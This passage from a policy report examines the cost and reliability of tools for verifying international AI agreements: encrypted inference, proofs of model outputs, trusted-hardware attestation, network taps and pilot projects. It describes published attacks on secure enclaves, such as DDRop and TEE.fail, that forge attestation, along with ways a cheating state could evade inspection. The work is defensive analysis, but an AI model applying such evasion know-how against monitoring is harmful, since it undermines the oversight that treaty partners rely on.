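A language model mostly performs multiplications. Developers measure its size in parameters, the values that training adjusts, and the length of text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word.

*FuseFSS* (2026) uses multiparty computation to run BERT-large, which has about 340 million parameters and analyses text but doesn't write it. Two servers, each with an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor (GPU), took 3.0 seconds to process 128 tokens, or about 100 words. Sigma, an earlier system of the same type, took 4.0 seconds. Without this protection, a GPU does the same job in milliseconds.

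The servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes to process those 100 words. They also used up 37 gigabytes of keys, which had to be prepared in advance and worked for only one input. The exchange would take about six seconds on the slower of the two modelled networks, which carries 400 megabytes a second. Delivering the keys over the same network would take another minute and a half, although this could happen overnight. If a cloud company charges nine cents per outgoing gigabyte, the exchange costs about 21 cents, while the GPU time costs less than half a cent.

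Homomorphic encryption needs very little network traffic but far more computing, at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as multiparty computation according to Liu and colleagues. Themis, the system described in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), took 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU to run a model with 8 billion parameters on an encrypted input of 128 tokens. An earlier method, adapted to the same model and hardware, took 1,651.9 seconds. Without encryption, the task requires about two operations per parameter for each token, or two trillion in all, which an H100 completes in well under a tenth of a second. Encryption therefore made the task at least several thousand times slower.

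That covers only reading the prompt. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the model. *Cachemir* (2026) addresses this stage with an encrypted version of the cache that ordinary models use to avoid repeating earlier work.

Much of the delay arises because the encryption scheme supports only addition and multiplication. A language model also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots, which Themis replaces with polynomials because they use only those two operations. A polynomial needs more terms to handle a wider range of numbers, so a few unusually large values inside the model can slow the calculation for all the others. After a certain number of multiplications, the server must also refresh the encrypted data, which is slow. It also has to convert the model's parameters into a form that fits the encrypted data. This conversion was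 the earlier method's main bottleneck, and Themis saves time by using each converted parameter several times.

Themis also depends on assumptions that rivals might reject. It hides the client's text but doesn't protect the model's parameters, and it assumes that the server runs the calculation correctly.

More hardware helps, though so far not nearly enough. *Cerium* (2025) spreads encrypted calculations over as many as eight GPUs, and *TurboFHE* (2026) also uses several. Cerium matched the accuracy of the unencrypted versions of two small models, one for images and one for text. But unless the software also improves, eight GPUs can be at most eight times as fast as one, and Themis would need to be 366 times as fast to read its 100 words in a second. Engineers have also designed chips specifically for homomorphic encryption, but they have tested the best-known academic designs mainly in simulation.

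### Proving what a model produced

The time needed to prove a model's output has fallen much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-7B. It also repeats an estimate that another system, zkLLM, would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, after 23 days spent preparing commitments. *DiFR* concludes that such proofs are impractical for commercial use.

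A year later, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reported proving all the calculations behind 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on a single RTX PRO 6000. Part of the difference comes from how proving time is calculated. Once a text is finished, one proof can cover all of its tokens, so multiplying the time for one pass by 2,000 greatly overstates the total time. Solberg finds Sable 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token.

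A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it checks. For the 4,096-token request, the GPU computes the answer in about two seconds, which costs about 0.14 cents. The proof then takes another 92.5 seconds and costs another 6.4 cents. A company that served a million such requests a day would need about 24 GPUs to answer them, costing about $1,400 a day. Proving every answer would require another 1,070 GPUs and cost another $64,000 a day.

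An inspector rarely needs a proof of every answer. Suppose the company secretly uses a different model for 1% of requests. If it first commits to all of its answers and the inspector then picks 300 at random, the chance that none of them came from the different model is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector would catch the company about 95% of the time, and the 300 proofs would cost about $19.

But the company would first have to change its model. GPUs normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the software and with how many requests the GPU handles at once. A proof needs a calculation that gives exactly the same result every time, so Sable uses a version of the model that works in whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points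 of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. They reveal a little about the model each time, and about 20,000 of them would give away its parameters, so Solberg intends the system for models that are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, does hide the parameters. On one H100, it proves about 111 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. At that rate, a passage of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. By default, FlashProve confirms only the one token that follows the passage, and it can't tell if the company has cut an answer short. (Solberg built the competing system and so has a reason to point out such gaps.)

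Proofs about training still take much more computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports taking 41 to 59 seconds to prove one pass of 512 tokens through models with between one and two billion parameters. Developers often train even small models on a trillion tokens or more. At 50 seconds per 512 tokens, proving one pass over a trillion tokens would take about 3,100 years of machine time, even without the extra calculations that adjust the model after each pass. Inspectors would therefore have to check samples of the training run.

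Much faster checks are available to people who can accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the company commits to the model's internal values and the checker opens a small part of them. It reports that committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needs 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. The guarantee is weaker because it assumes that a false calculation would leave visibly different values, and a well-funded cheat would look for exceptions.

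### What cost rules out

Trusted hardware adds the least overhead of any way to run a model on hidden data. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA H200 GPU and found an overhead of 11.2% to 38.3%, which fell as prompts got longer. The baseline was an ordinary protected machine, so the overhead compared with an unprotected one would be higher. Even at 38.3%, an answer that would otherwise start after 100 milliseconds would start after 138.

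| Method | Model, input and hardware | Time with protection or proof | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation | BERT-large, 128 tokens, two RTX PRO 6000s | 3.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds with an earlier system; milliseconds unprotected |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens, one H100 | 366.4 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds unprotected (estimate) |
| Proof that is not zero-knowledge | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens, one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | About 2 seconds without a proof |
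| Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens, one H100 | About 9 seconds | About 0.1 seconds without a proof (estimate) |
| Trusted hardware | Llama-3.1-8B, one H200 | 11.2–38.3% overhead | An ordinary protected machine |

The amount of computing required is no longer a serious obstacle to calculating totals and simple statistics, handling sealed bids, proving a random sample of a model's answers, or running a model on trusted hardware. It still rules out proving a whole training run and makes routine conversations with an encrypted chatbot impractical.

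An encrypted AI auditor for a treaty is harder to judge, because governments can afford a lot of computing. A thousand pages of documents come to about 650,000 tokens. Reading them with Themis, 128 tokens at a time, would take about 517 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, this would cost about $1,550, and 100 GPUs would finish in just over five hours. But the model would process only about 100 words at once, so it could not connect a shipping record on page 12 with an invoice on page 800. It would also be much weaker than the models people would want to trust to judge treaty compliance.

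AI progress could help here. Encryption requires more computation for larger models, so it would help a great deal if developers could make an 8-billion-parameter model as good at weighing evidence as today's largest ones. That counts against premise 2 of the thesis, at least for this tool, because better AI would bring the tool into use sooner. Until then, a capable auditor has to run on trusted hardware.

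### When the machine's owner is the suspect

Intel and AMD make the main trusted execution environments for servers. Intel's SGX protects individual programs. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share one physical server. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the protection to GPUs.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three ways to defeat these hardware protections with a small device attached to the server's memory. One of them, Battering RAM, used a device costing about $50 to expose protected data on Intel and AMD servers. On AMD servers it also broke attestation, so the processor certified a virtual machine that had a hidden back door. Keysight (2025) compares it with WireTap, which cost about $1,000 and exposed data protected by SGX. Both attacks worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

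TEE.fail followed in October, cost under $1,000 and worked on the current generation of memory, DDR5. The researchers extracted the keys used to sign attestation reports from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date. With these keys, they ran work outside the protected area of an NVIDIA GPU while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. For a treaty, this is worse than a data leak, because anyone with a stolen signing key can produce false reports that look valid.

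Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to prevent these attacks. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research does not change its position on physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, the same answer it had already given the Battering RAM researchers in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly what such products should protect against.

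*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can also change what happens inside a server that uses DDR5 memory. The attacker needs $159 in parts, control of the server's software and one short visit to install the device. The processor can check that its memory is encrypted but not that the contents are current, a guarantee called freshness. DDRop affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers also forged attestation, so that a virtual machine with a back door passed as a trusted one.

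TDX has an optional stronger mode, which helps the cloud customer more than the treaty partner. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), De Meulemeester and colleagues read another customer's data only in the default mode. But they say owners could still forge reports about their own virtual machines in the stronger mode. They told Intel and AMD about the attack before publishing. Both companies had already declared physical attacks out of scope.

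Other attacks need no device on the memory. In *Mior* (2026), made public in November, a team at ETH Zurich read and changed protected data on an AMD server and forged its attestation reports. The attacker must control the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) and the BIOS (the software that starts the server), and needs an add-on such as a graphics card. The attack on protected data worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team tested one chip of AMD's Zen 5 generation and thinks two earlier generations may be affected. AMD responded with firmware fixes, since its design is supposed to withstand a hostile BIOS. *SKYFALL* describes another AMD flaw, made public the same week, that leaks data from protected virtual machines.

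The last finding concerns attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It lets a customer, such as the hospital described earlier, check a machine and send it data over the same connection. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The research found that a customer could check a genuine machine but send its data to a compromised one, because the attestation report shows what software is running but not where. The team tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The Internet Engineering Task Force is adding mathematical checks of the protocol to its work on a standard.

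### Which flaws software can fix

| Finding | What the attacker needs | Affected products | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access and a $50 device | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | New hardware |
| WireTap | Physical access and about $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | New hardware |
| TEE.fail | Control of the server, physical access and under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5; indirectly NVIDIA's GPUs | New hardware, or costly changes to each customer's software |
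| DDRop | Control of the server, a short visit and $159 of parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | New hardware |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and an add-on such as a graphics card | SEV-SNP on Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware |
| Attested TLS diversion | A compromised machine that receives the diverted connection | Systems that use attested TLS, including Meta's and Edgeless's | A redesigned protocol or a separate check of location |

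Even a software fix takes months to reach customers. AMD's first firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but the company planned to give server makers the complete update only in December. The server makers then have to pass it on, and owners have to install it. A dishonest owner would prefer not to, so the checker must refuse reports from machines with old firmware.

Refusing old firmware works only if the report states the correct version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret value from which AMD's Milan processors derive their signing keys. Someone with this value could sign a report that lists the latest firmware, whatever the machine is really running. An update can fix the vulnerability, but it doesn't protect a secret that has already been extracted.

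The physical attacks are harder to fix because they exploit a design choice. Processor makers left out freshness checks so that encryption could cover all of a cloud server's large memory, and restoring the checks means changing the processor. These flaws therefore push back the hardware date in the timing model, and neither a better AI model nor a new standard will bring it forward much.

A company may still fix a flaw that it calls "out of scope". AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes in December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access, although the company said it lay outside what SEV-SNP promises. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX, which TEE.fail and DDRop both defeated. Amir's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (2026) reports that AMD is building physical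 protection into the back of some chips. That should make it harder to attack the silicon itself, but the devices used in 2025 and 2026 attached to the memory outside it.

### From cloud customers to treaty partners

The makers' position is fairly reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider. The provider has guards, thousands of other customers and a reputation to lose. The customer mainly fears a hacker who takes over the server's software, or perhaps a single corrupt technician. SecurityWeek lists law enforcement and tampering during shipping as other ways to reach the hardware, but few customers would expect either.

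In an agreement between rival governments, a government suspected of cheating owns the building and employs the guards. It can spend years on one chip, with a budget millions of times larger than $159, and ruin hundreds of processors while it practises. A rogue cloud operator tries to read a customer's secrets, but a government that breaks an agreement wants to send false reports about its own machines, so the forged attestation in DDRop and Mior is more alarming to a treaty partner than the leaks.

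Another problem is that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the chips, are all American companies. SC Media reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency is among those questioning whether confidential computing can give European governments real independence, since they would still depend on the manufacturer. A rival of the United States would have stronger doubts.

Defenders of attestation can reply that a treaty need not rely on the chip alone. Inspectors could watch servers arrive, seal them and return to check. Most of the physical attacks leave a device in the machine, at least for a while. If 1% of a very large number of servers contain such a device, opening 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, as in the example of the sampled proofs.

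Random inspection is much worse at detecting a stolen key. The owner needs to tamper with only one server in 10,000, and opening 300 would find it 3% of the time. The owner could also remove the device after stealing the key, so seals would have to be in place before the owner is alone with the machine. An inventory of chips would help too. Each chip has its own identity, so a checker who knows which chips are in the building can notice if one is signing reports for several machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a protected virtual machine to a known data centre, which would also help with the problem Sardar's team found.

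Liu and colleagues suggest putting servers in tamper-proof cages, but leave the development of such cages to future work. If someone opened a cage, it could erase the server's memory, cut the power or physically destroy the machine. An employee or a hired guard could also watch the server. The proposal was meant for organisations that keep their own servers in somebody else's building and choose the cages themselves. Under a treaty, the server's owner is the party that might cheat, so both sides would have to accept the cage's design and be able to check that nobody had altered it.

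Attestation could cover every machine with little overhead, and inspectors could add another layer of security by demanding cryptographic proofs for a random sample of the results. The proofs don't depend on the chip, so a stolen signing key would not help the owner forge them. But they cover only the work that the owner declares. Neither the proofs nor attestation would reveal an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would still need other ways to find undeclared chips.

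## Feasibility studies and pilots for checking AI agreements

Checking a rival government's AI development is one of the hardest jobs proposed for coordination tools. The government under inspection owns the computers, can order its companies to help it cheat, and has good reasons to keep its models and data secret. The evidence on whether such checks could work consists of desk studies, cost estimates and a few small pilots.

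The most detailed desk study is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields ranging from computer security and chip hardware to international relations. They asked the experts to find errors and gaps in their analysis, or to answer narrower technical questions, so the experts' participation is not evidence that they thought verification would succeed.

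### Four checks and six ways to make them

The study covers rules on AI work that uses thousands of specialised chips for several months. Suppose a government declares that it used 20,000 chips from March to June to train a model. The other side has to check that the chips were used as declared, and that the model follows the agreed rules, for instance by passing a test for dangerous abilities. It also has to check that the declared data centres did no other large job, and that there are no hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will target the weakest check. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time, but the search for hidden data centres would catch one only 20% of the time, the government would build a hidden data centre and have a 20% chance of being caught.

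Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four checks on its own. One would use security features inside AI chips to keep signed records of what the chips ran. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy data as it passes between computers, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

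The layers that rely on people need little new technology, so governments could start with them. Building a leading model takes hundreds of staff, any of whom might reveal a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But nobody knows how well relying on staff would work against a state that used a small, loyal and closely watched team. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could reveal a violation. Better AI could therefore weaken some of the checks that are closest to being ready.

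The chip-based layer gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but it relies on hardware held by the party being checked, and researchers have repeatedly broken into such hardware. Taps and sensors avoid this problem because both sides can inspect a simple device more easily than an AI chip. But they observe the chip only from outside, so inspectors have to infer what it did. They also produce too much data to keep in full. A tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only samples.

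### The open problems

Baker and colleagues list 14 research and infrastructure problems that they consider important, difficult and neglected. The table sorts them by the main kind of work each needs.

| Layer | Hardware | Computer science | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Open, heavily tested designs for the security features | Establish what a chip ran even if its owner disguised the code; check that a scanned chip matches its published design | Get chip makers to adopt the designs |
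| Network taps | Design and make the taps; build small computing clusters that both sides can guard | Work out from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared job | |
| Sensors | Design and make the sensors; build tamper-proof enclosures for servers | Detect code and data made to fool a partial re-run; predict how much power a declared job should use | |
| All technical layers | | | Research funding; pilot programmes; red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat the system |

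Five of the problems are mainly about hardware, five about computer science and four about organisation, though some could go in more than one column. Matching a scanned chip to its design, for example, requires powerful microscopes as well as software. The layers that rely on people are missing from this count, partly because the research was unclassified.

None of the 14 problems is the lack of a more capable AI model, which supports premise 2 of the bottleneck thesis. But the list also suggests that the techniques are unfinished. According to Baker and colleagues, telling from network traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared job is an unsolved problem. Paying for standards, legal work and purchases would not solve it. AI can also help researchers work on the five computer science problems, so premise 3, that better AI doesn't speed up the other inputs, is weaker here than it is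 for a regulator's approval.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they still expect that a determined state could get round the chips, taps and sensors until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. Both findings can be true because outlining a defence is much easier than building one that survives an attack.

### What governments could check with existing hardware

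How much new hardware an agreement needs depends on how much access governments will allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that key decision-makers are committed to making verification work. In that case, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that no chips are removed.

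Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would need only minor changes to existing equipment. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full update is about 200 gigabytes, whereas a page of text is a few kilobytes. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. The inspectors would need physical access to the chips, but not to any code. New training methods that exchange less data would make this approach less effective, and Scher and Thiergart count progress in such methods among the main difficulties for verification.

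According to the review, the vast majority of the approaches it covered still need years of research and development. The most useful ones to start early include data centres that both sides trust and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A FlexHEG is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. An enclosure around it might destroy the chip if anyone tampers with it.

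Harack, in a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from much less favourable assumptions. AI developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and they quickly find ways to get more from the same chips. Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which future treaties may also cover. Under these conditions, governments are unlikely to give inspectors free access, so the verification technology has to protect secrets as well as detect cheating.

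Harack concludes that governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project, because the institution running the project would show its members how it used their resources. Governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute. Harack thinks they could after a few years of serious effort, including installing specialised checking hardware in data centres and building one data centre that both sides have verified. For AI-enabled weapons, the prospects for verification improve only from "very limited" to "limited" after five years.

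The two studies differ mainly in what they assume governments will tolerate. Scher and Thiergart write that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, similarly concludes in a 2026 report on automated AI research that a reliable international agreement today would probably require intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

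This complicates the timing model, which assumed that a tool always needs both its hardware and its institutions. If governments would admit inspectors to every data centre by month 40, an agreement could start then with existing equipment. If they would never accept such inspections but would accept sealed devices by month 60, the agreement would have to wait until month 60, and devices ready by month 48 would be early enough. Better hardware is therefore most valuable when governments want an agreement but refuse the inspections it would otherwise require.

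### How long the hardware would take

Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the technology, then having world-class experts attack it, and only then manufacturing it. This order makes sense because mistakes in hardware are expensive to correct. NVIDIA shipped roughly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, and replacing that many AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

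Several researchers therefore want to add devices to existing chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya wants a system that engineers can build from parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For chips worth $120 billion, those limits are $12 billion and $1.2 billion.

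Some of the parts could be much cheaper. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the upfront cost of taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the facility. Tapping the traffic inside the data centre is harder because there is so much more of it. Baker and colleagues think that precise checks might need one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. One device per rack of servers would be much easier to supply but would leave larger margins of error.

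| What has to be ready | Estimated time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Could start immediately | Scher and Thiergart's judgement, if governments allow access |
| Taps and other devices made from existing parts | Weeks or months to deploy | Cankaya's design goal |
| One type of FlexHEG for existing chips | Less than two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
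| Verified rules on what data centres compute | A few years | Harack's estimate, assuming serious effort |
| New AI chips with better security | Years | Cankaya's assumption about ordinary lead times |

None of these figures comes from a completed project. They also measure different things, since Cankaya's figure of weeks or months covers deployment but not the research that has to come first.

Old chips may matter less over time because production is growing fast. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that NVIDIA shipped about 500,000 H100 processors in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. If the company had added a reliable security feature at the start of 2024, at least three quarters of the H100s from those two years would have had it, without any being replaced. But the other 500,000 would be far more than the few thousand chips that might be enough for a violation, so inspectors would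 have to track the older chips or fit devices to them.

As with drafting standards, researchers can do much of this work before governments sign anything. If design and testing take 24 months and manufacture and installation another 12, finishing design and testing beforehand cuts the wait after signing from three years to one. The research would be useful even before anyone knew what the agreement would prohibit, because most of the proposed rules depend on being able to identify what a data centre ran.

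Waiting also makes verification harder. IFP reports that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 next year and 100 the year after, which is too few for any of these systems to detect reliably. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think its purpose would be to monitor the most advanced models, which still need large clusters, so that governments have time to prepare before others can build similar models cheaply. Governments would have less time if AI progressed faster.

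### Pilots since 2025

The current pilots build on a fairly simple design. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a tap on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. Each tap computes hashes of the data passing through it, and these hashes commit the owner to the data, as in the sealed bids.

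In Cankaya's full system, the inspecting side receives only these signed hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the data. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the owner must load the matching data into a sealed facility with no outside connection. Computers there re-run the work and report only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether an approved model produced the output. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each computes the hashes on its own hardware and the two compare results. The design still needs guards, cameras and inspections to keep the taps on the right cables.

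Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with a method for re-running a model's work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the equipment, a rack of NVIDIA H200 processors, but gives no measured results. The firm is also working on memory wipes, which would show that a machine has no room for a hidden model. An inspector sends enough random numbers to fill the machine's memory, then asks for them back. A machine that had kept something else in memory could not return them all.

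Amodo's *Memory Wipes* explains why wiping a computer's memory is difficult. Users can't see the details of the memory, and a small part of it may be impossible to overwrite. The firm wants a wipe to take minutes, but an early test on a rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to store many copies of a large model.

Lucid Computing, a start-up that sells verification technology, plans to test a wider range of devices under attack. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. Lucid will install equipment on two servers, each with eight H100 processors, to check where the servers are, which model they have loaded and what jobs they run. The institute's red team will plan its attacks on the system without showing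 them to Lucid beforehand. Both sides have agreed to publish the results, including failures.

This arrangement is better than most companies' tests of their own products, but so far it has only set targets. Lucid wants to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%, and to detect when someone moves the processors or sends more data over the network than the rules allow. Amodo writes that the testbed is already operating, while Lucid says it is just getting started and still asking which claims to test.

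Even if Lucid meets its 10% target, power meters alone would be too imprecise for a large site. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a consistent 10% error could hide the work of 10,000 chips, and Baker and colleagues count a few thousand as large-scale. Lucid says that its system would not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has solved how to expand from two servers to 100,000 processors. It also cites a review by Amodo that rates several parts of the field as "not on track", including the security of the computers that do the re-running and the assurance that taps are properly installed. Both firms benefit if funders think the field needs more work, though these ratings do little to promote their own products.

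Location checks are simpler because they establish only where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which servers around the world send a chip a request and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds of the request must come from a chip no more than 500 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another computer near the server could then sign replies in its place.

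The main use for location checks now is to catch smuggling. IFP wants the US Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on AI chips. The law would create a large market for one verification technology even without a treaty. Widespread location checks would also help a future agreement by making it harder to fill a hidden data centre with chips that are supposed to be elsewhere.

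The UK AI Security Institute has also run a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. The pilot used the confidential-computing features of existing chips to run safety tests on AI without exposing either side's secrets. All three organisations wanted the test to succeed, so it is useful evidence that the method works between partners but little evidence that it would work between rivals.

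### Funding and the 2026 proposals

Very little money has gone into this work compared with what it would cost. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms, some of it for purposes other than verification. The total is at most about $14 million over two years. IFP reports that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification.

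The equipment alone could use up all of that money. According to IFP, one modern rack of AI servers can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. It also cites RAND's estimate of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data centre and $277–345 million for a larger one. Those data centres are meant to protect AI models from theft, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of one designed for verification.

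*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an earlier essay for IFP by Ammann and Dalrymple, called for a dedicated, publicly backed research programme. In 2026 IFP reported that no organisation was yet responsible for making sure verification technology would be ready if governments needed it. It now proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The consortium would give researchers access to hardware, award prizes and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants research programmes at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation, which has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for new research organisations in all fields.

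Some evidence suggests that prizes can speed up this kind of research. IFP describes the ZPrize, an earlier series of competitions that paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times. Researchers might have found some of these improvements anyway, but the result supports premise 4 for well-defined technical problems. It would be much harder to define a prize for persuading chip makers to adopt a slower but safer design.

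Philanthropists could pay for the prototypes, but they have less influence over access. IFP thinks competing AI companies will probably cooperate closely only if the government takes part, and that the government can specify what an international agreement would need to check. More money alone would therefore leave some of the organisational problems in Baker and colleagues' table unsolved.

### How well the tests represent a hostile state

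A desk study can only cover attacks that its authors and interviewees think of. Baker and colleagues searched for ways around each layer and had experts look for more, but a government could spend years searching for another. The layers might also fail together. If six layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 98%. But if there were a 30% chance that the state could defeat all six at once, perhaps by running the violation from a secret site with a few trusted staff, the overall chance of detection would fall to about 69%.

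Pilots can show that a system fails more easily than they can show that it works. If Lucid's red team breaks in, a government could too, but if it fails, a government with more money, more time and control of the building might still succeed. IFP proposes a tougher competition, in which each team runs its own small cluster, signs mock agreements with the others, and wins prizes for cheating undetected or catching another team cheating. IFP concedes that no such contest will match the best state attackers, and that ordinary red-teaming would probably miss a blackmailed employee or a flaw hidden in a chip during manufacture.

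Cankaya argues that inspectors have one large advantage, because a government that wants to stay in an agreement while breaking it must avoid detection every time, whereas they need to catch it only once. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. If the gain is worth 10 and the penalty is 100, a detection rate just above 10% is enough. Sampling can achieve that much more cheaply than watching everything. Cankaya also acknowledges that a cheating government can build a copy of the system and practise on it in secret. The penalty depends on whether other governments would actually respond, which no technical pilot can test.

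Pilots can provide better evidence about false alarms. A hash that fails to match could mean cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray, and Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every fault as a violation. If inspectors screened five million jobs a day and one in a million failed by accident, they would have five unexplained failures a day to investigate. But small pilots will miss many of the rarer faults. Sixteen processors running for 18 months accumulate about 8,800 processor-days, which a data centre with 100,000 processors reaches in just over two hours.

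The most realistic attackers work for intelligence agencies, and IFP wants American agencies to test the pilot data centre. IFP admits that US involvement could make other governments trust the technology less, but thinks speed probably matters more. The tests might satisfy the United States, but a rival would have no reason to accept the results. Each side would therefore have to run its own attacks on the system, and might keep quiet about any weakness it could use later.

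## Arms-control history: when checking was possible but agreement did not follow

Governments have far more experience checking each other's nuclear weapons than each other's AI. If poor instruments were the main obstacle to agreement, treaties should have followed when the instruments improved. Treaties did follow for some kinds of nuclear test, but governments have still not made full use of the methods scientists developed for checking underground tests and warheads.

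### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each side could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, for instance by its radioactive debris. Foreign instruments could detect an underground explosion only as a tremor, which seismologists could not always distinguish from an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

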